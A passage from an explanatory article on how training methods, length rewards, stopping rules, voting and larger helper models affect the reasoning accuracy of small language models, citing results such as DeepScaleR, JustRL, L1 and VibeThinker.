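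If length itself caused most errors, shortening the traces should raise accuracy. Su and colleagues trained their two 1.5B models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was right. Answers became 30% to 60% shorter, but accuracy stayed roughly level. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on either the shortest or the longest of ten traces for each of 1,000 questions. Training on the short traces gave slightly higher scores on the maths competitions, 57.9% against 56.0% for the 32B model and 18.0% against 16.8% for the 7B model. But the 7B model did just as well when trained on randomly chosen traces.

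Researchers can also shorten traces by adjusting a model's internal activations while it writes, and this tends to lower accuracy. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), the adjustment made responses 8% to 20% shorter across the models tested, and Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The adjustment might damage the reasoning as well as shorten it. *ThinkEdit* (2025) tested both shortening and lengthening the reasoning on GSM8K. Shortening it lowered accuracy at every model size, while lengthening it raised accuracy only in the larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

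## Which training and limits make longer reasoning pay for small models

Cutting traces short rarely makes small models more accurate, so length alone can't be the usual problem. The remedies that do work suggest other causes. Training on more traces helped some small models recover from a poor start in distillation, editing a few weights stopped one model from looping, and a search tool supplied missing facts. Reinforcement learning has brought some of the largest gains without changing a model's size, which suggests that small models often reason badly at length because of their training.

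### Rewarding a model's own answers

A distilled model copies its teacher's traces, even where it could not have continued them itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own. A widely used method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

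Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in the others less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each success. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If "wait" tends to start useful checks, it will appear more often in right attempts and become more likely. If it tends to start loops that use up the token limit, it will become less likely. Distillation doesn't give the small model this signal, because developers normally keep only the teacher's successful traces.

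With this method, a model learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, because they all get the same reward. A weak model therefore needs some ability before it can improve this way, which is one reason to distil it first. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two methods complement each other, because the teacher's ability limits what distillation can achieve and reinforcement learning can take the student further.

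### Small models that improved

DeepScaleR showed in early 2025 that a small distilled model could still improve with further training. Luo, Tan and colleagues (a different team from the one that measured the dip after fine-tuning) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition problems. They raised the limit on its answers from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. According to the model page *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, AIME accuracy reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages. The model also trained for longer with each stage, so the higher limits don't account for the whole increase.

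Nvidia's ProRL continued training the same distilled model for longer, in eight stages. He and colleagues used a much simpler recipe for JustRL, with one stage, fixed settings and a reward for correct final answers only. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo built from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. These are the scores before and after training, in percent, with small differences between teams' measurements of the same starting model:

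| Model (1.5B) | Token limit in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8,000 to 24,000 | 28.8 → 43.1 | 22.7 → 31.5 | 15.9 → 20.5 |
| ProRL | 8,000 to 16,000 | 28.5 → 48.1 | 22.7 → 33.3 | 15.9 → 41.8 |
| JustRL | 16,000 | 29.9 → 52.6 | 22.4 → 38.8 | not tested |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 16,000 to 32,000 | 6.7 → 80.3 | 4.3 → 74.4 | 16.4 → 46.7 |

VibeThinker-1.5B narrowly beat the original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 79.8% and 70.0% on the two AIME tests. The Weibo team fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning, so its improvement over the base model combines the effects of both steps.

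During fine-tuning, the team looked for versions of the model that could solve a problem in at least one of several attempts, even if their average accuracy wasn't the highest, and merged the best of these into one. Unlike copying one style of solution, this gives the later training more correct answers to reward. That training, which used reinforcement learning, made the successful approaches more frequent and put most weight on problems that the model solved about half the time.

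JustRL provides the clearest evidence on length. Its model's answers averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at the start of training, fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps, and stayed there while accuracy rose for another 3,000 steps. The model therefore improved mostly by reasoning better at the same length, and much of its earlier output was unnecessary. The reward included no explicit length penalty, but answers over the limit of about 15,000 tokens received no reward, which also favours shorter answers.

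Reinforcement learning can also lengthen traces. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that as training continues, models tend to write longer answers to questions they already solve correctly. This extra length is a side effect of training and isn't needed to answer the questions.

### A stronger successor with three billion parameters

The Weibo team followed its first model with a larger one in June 2026, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and fine-tuned it on problems that each had several solutions written by stronger models. For a second round, they dropped every trace with fewer than 5,000 tokens and kept only problems that the 1.5B model failed at least three quarters of the time. They then used reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and science, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

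The finished model scored 91.4% on AIME 2025, 94.3% on AIME 2026 and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B scored 79.8%, 84.0% and 62.0%. A 3B model can therefore benefit from training on the kind of long trace that made Qwen2.5-3B worse in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two efforts differ in the amount and quality of data, the starting model and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the different results.

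The best token limit differed between the two Weibo models. Starting with a short limit and raising it in stages had helped the 1.5B model, but early cut-offs made the 3B model shorten its reasoning or leave it incomplete, and raising the limit later only partly fixed this. Xu and colleagues suspect that the 1.5B model's early traces were noisy and the short limit removed much of that noise, while the 3B model had learned from cleaner traces, so the limit cut useful reasoning. If they are right, developers should set the limit based on how a model uses its reasoning as well as on its size.

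### Leaked tests and missing knowledge

Test problems in the training data may have inflated some of these scores. Researchers disagree about whether Qwen2.5 models saw MATH-500 during training. Xu and colleagues point out that the AIME 2025 problems appeared only after VibeThinker-1.5B's base model was released in September 2024. The base model therefore can't have trained on them, but they could have been in the later fine-tuning data or in the training data of the models that supplied solutions. The team removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test, although reworded problems could remain.

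VibeThinker-3B's results on fresh programming contests are harder to explain by leaks. In LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, 123 of its 128 first submissions passed, close to Gemini 3 Flash's 124. But those 128 submissions covered only 32 problems, which each model attempted four times.

The gap is larger on science questions. VibeThinker-3B beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 by 94.3% to 91.7%, but scored 70.2% on GPQA to Gemini's 91.9%. Xu and colleagues propose that methods of reasoning can be compressed into few parameters, while facts need more parameters than a small model has. This fits the evidence that a reasoning trace can't supply a fact the model never learned. But size isn't the only influence on GPQA scores, since Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2% with only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B.

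The apparent gains in knowledge at 1.5 billion parameters also need caution, because part of them may come from a better ability to finish and state an answer. The starting scores of about 16% on GPQA are below chance, so many of the answers were probably unfinished or unreadable. Yang, Yue and colleagues measured 33.8% for the same distilled model that scores 15.9% in the table. From that higher starting score, ProRL's gain would shrink from 26 points to 8.

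Training can also protect a small reasoning model's ability to follow instructions. VibeThinker-3B scored 93.4% on IFEval after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping to required formats, word choices and item counts. On the same test, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 8 points lower with thinking mode on than with it off. The two models differ in many ways, but VibeThinker-3B's high score suggests that long traces don't necessarily make a small model worse at following instructions.

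### Rewards that limit length

Developers can also build a limit into the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, continued DeepScaleR's training with prompts that named a target length, such as "Think for 1024 tokens". The reward was

*r* = *c* − *α* × |*n*target − *n*|

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens the model wrote, and *α* is 0.0003. If the target is 2,000 tokens, a right answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.7 and a wrong answer of exactly 2,000 earns 0. A right answer that misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens earns less than a wrong answer on target.

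This version, L1-Exact, also penalises answers that are shorter than the target length. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as a maximum. The reward is zero for wrong answers and increases for correct answers the further they stay below the maximum, up to 1.

The trained models became more accurate as the target length rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and each doubling added about the same number of points. This is direct evidence that a 1.5B model can benefit from longer reasoning. The trend was weaker on MMLU, probably because its questions depend more on knowledge.

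At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than DeepScaleR did when software cut off its traces at the limit or added "Wait" to prolong them. Both models had the same number of tokens, but L1 had learned to plan a solution that fit. Many of the losses that researchers see at small budgets may therefore result more from inadequate training for the limit than from a need for longer traces.

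L1-Max also did well with short answers. Over four maths tests, it averaged 46.2% with about 720 tokens, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 41.0% with about 750. With slightly more tokens, L1-Max beat GPT-4o by 47.8% to 45.6%. Learning to reason at length evidently gave the small model skills it could use in a few hundred tokens.

However, L1-Max did worse than DeepScaleR on hard questions. In the scores that Xu and colleagues collected, L1-Max solved 21.0% of AIME 2025 and DeepScaleR solved 31.5%. Their scores differed by only 3 points on MATH-500, an easier test. Aggarwal and Welleck had limited computing power, so they trained L1 with at most 4,000 tokens, far below DeepScaleR's 24,000. A version of DeepScaleR trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length reward scored only about 1% higher than L1-Exact and about the same as L1-Max, so the low limit seems to explain the loss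 better than the reward does.

### When a length penalty damages reasoning

A simpler reward gives 1 to a right answer within the limit and 0 to everything else. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, tested it on the 1.5B distilled model with a target of 4,000 tokens. During training, the average answer length first fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. Once the length had settled, accuracy continued to improve or recovered from an early drop, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the answers had shortened would miss these gains.

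The outcome depended heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. Wu, Xu and colleagues split the problems by whether the model solved them in more than half of its attempts. Training on only the hard problems made the model's answers much shorter and less accurate. The model earned so few rewards on these problems that training pushed it more toward short answers than correct ones. Training on only the easy problems was stable, and the model did about as well on AIME 2025 as it did after training on all the problems.

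The treatment of wrong answers also mattered. When the researchers left all wrong answers out of the training signal, it contained only short right answers that earned a reward and long right answers that didn't. The model learned to write short answers and stopped reasoning. When they left out the long right answers instead of penalising them, the model wrote slightly more and became more accurate. They also tested a harsher penalty from an earlier system, which worked best when the finished model was limited to 2,000 tokens but reduced its accuracy when the limit was 32,000.

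In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) traced similar losses to the training method. At the start of training with a 4,000-token limit, all 16 attempts at nearly half the problems earned no reward, mostly because they were too long. Under GRPO, the model can't learn from such problems. The usual safeguard against large changes in training also tended to block updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models use to try another approach.

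The team filtered out problems whose attempts all had the same reward, loosened the safeguard, and compared rewards across a whole batch of problems. The 7B distilled model's answers then became about 70% shorter without losing accuracy, whereas with ordinary GRPO, accuracy had kept falling as the answers shrank. The shorter traces were therefore long enough for most of these problems, and the earlier loss had come from how the model learned to write them.

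Penalizing answers that came within 4,000 tokens of the limit worked less well when He and colleagues tried it in JustRL. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%, and the model tried a narrower range of approaches. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to preserve what their model could already do, while JustRL was still learning to solve new problems. A penalty may do more harm while a model is still learning, because the first successful solution to a hard problem is often long.

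VibeThinker-3B's training avoided some of this risk by adding the preference for short answers only after a stage that rewarded accuracy alone. The preference only moved reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones. If three correct attempts use 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. A wrong answer still earns 0, however short it is. Xu and colleagues give no scores from before and after the later stage, so its effect on accuracy is unclear.

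### Knowing when to stop

Without further training, software can also stop a model that has already found its answer. One method interrupts the trace at intervals, forces a trial answer and calculates the probability the model gives that answer's tokens. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software ends the reasoning.

The earlier formula for rechecks suggests where the threshold should lie. Another recheck helps only while the current answer is less likely to be right than the answer endless rechecking would produce. In that invented example, the good reviser should therefore stop once it is 83% confident, and the poor one once it is 33% confident.

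Stopping when a model is confident works only if its confidence matches its accuracy. A small model that is 90% confident in a false fact will stop too early, and one that has low confidence in every result will never stop. Simpler signals are unreliable too, since the models in Caldarella and colleagues' study lost accuracy when they had to stop as soon as their answer settled.

A second model can provide the signal instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, pause a reasoning model at words such as "wait" and use a 72-billion-parameter model to check whether the steps are valid and the answer is complete. The second model's feedback is to stop, continue or correct course, and the first model is trained with reinforcement learning to act on it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the system was 7.19% more accurate than QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and used 81% fewer tokens. The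 low limit probably favoured the system, since an ordinary reasoning model often needs more than 8,000 tokens for an AIME problem.

Wang and colleagues also examined the 32B distilled model's reasoning traces on 200 MATH-500 questions. Prolonging the reasoning with words such as "wait" raised accuracy when the model had not yet found the right answer, but lowered it afterwards. A stopping rule could therefore help by ending the reasoning once the model finds the right answer, but it would have to recognise that answer without the answer key. A small model may be poor at this, and using a 72B judge removes much of the saving from using a small model.

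### Several short answers instead of one long one

Voting works without a judge because software picks the most common of several separate answers. With enough attempts, the vote is right whenever the right answer is more frequent than any single wrong one. Voting can therefore help a model even if most of its attempts fail, as long as its mistakes differ. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, voting helped the 1.5B distilled model even though most of its attempts at AIME problems failed.

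In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a model scored 70.3% when forced to write a single trace of about 16,000 tokens. When the same model used roughly as many tokens to write some 40 traces of normal length and the answer was chosen by vote, it scored roughly 92%. The gap overstates the advantage of voting over natural long reasoning, since the model would not have written such a long trace by itself.

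Shorter traces reduce the compute needed to vote among several answers. Liu and colleagues ran several answers in parallel from their 7B model with shortened reasoning and reported 27% higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than the original model reached in the same time. However, parallel answers use more tokens in total than a single answer that takes as long, so equal time doesn't mean equal compute.

The vote can also weight answers by the quality of their reasoning. For each of 32 answers, VibeThinker-3B picks out five claims on which the solution depends and tries to refute them. The answer's weight is the share of claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so an answer with one refuted claim counts about a third as much as an answer with none. This raised the model's score from 89.3% to 95.4% on HMMT 2025, another maths competition, and from 70.2% to 72.9% on GPQA. Xu and colleagues don't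 compare this method with a plain vote among the same 32 answers, which might have produced much of the gain. The smaller improvement on GPQA would make sense if many attempts lack the same fact.

### Help from a larger model

If small models make mistakes mainly when they reflect, a stronger model might only need to step in at those moments. *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this without further training. A small model writes most of the trace. When it starts a new paragraph with a phrase such as "wait" or "yeah", or writes that it will check something, a larger model writes the next short passage, and then the small model resumes. If the small model expresses doubt too often, the software inserts a sentence suggesting a search for wrong steps, and the larger model continues from there.

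These are the results for the 1.5B distilled model with helpers from the same family, and for the 7B model without help, in percent:

| Test | 1.5B alone | With 14B helper | With 32B helper | 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 25.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA | 33.8 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.5 |

The 32B model wrote only 17% to 21% of the tokens, but accuracy rose on every test and traces became 4% to 17% shorter. The gain is most reliable on MATH-500, with 31 more problems solved, compared with 6 more out of 90 on AIME and 2 more out of 40 on AMC. With Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus as the helper, the 1.5B model reached 90.0% on MATH-500 with traces averaging about 3,800 tokens, shorter than either model wrote alone.

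More reflection didn't reliably help unless the model that wrote it was strong enough. Yang and colleagues also had reasoning models guide Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, by writing the opening of each trace and a passage after every paragraph break. With the 1.5B reasoning model as guide, the 7B model's answers to AIME problems grew from 1,250 tokens to about 8,000, but it solved one fewer problem. It also lost 2 points on GPQA, although it gained 12.5 on AMC. With the 32B guide, it doubled its AIME score to 15.6% and gained 14 points on GPQA.

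These gains support the idea that small models have trouble with reflection, but don't show that it is the main problem. A strong model that wrote a fifth of the text at random points might help as much, and on GPQA the strong model could contribute facts as well as better checks. The unassisted 7B model also beat the assisted 1.5B model on all four tests, so much of the smaller model's weakness must lie in the four fifths of the trace that it still wrote itself.
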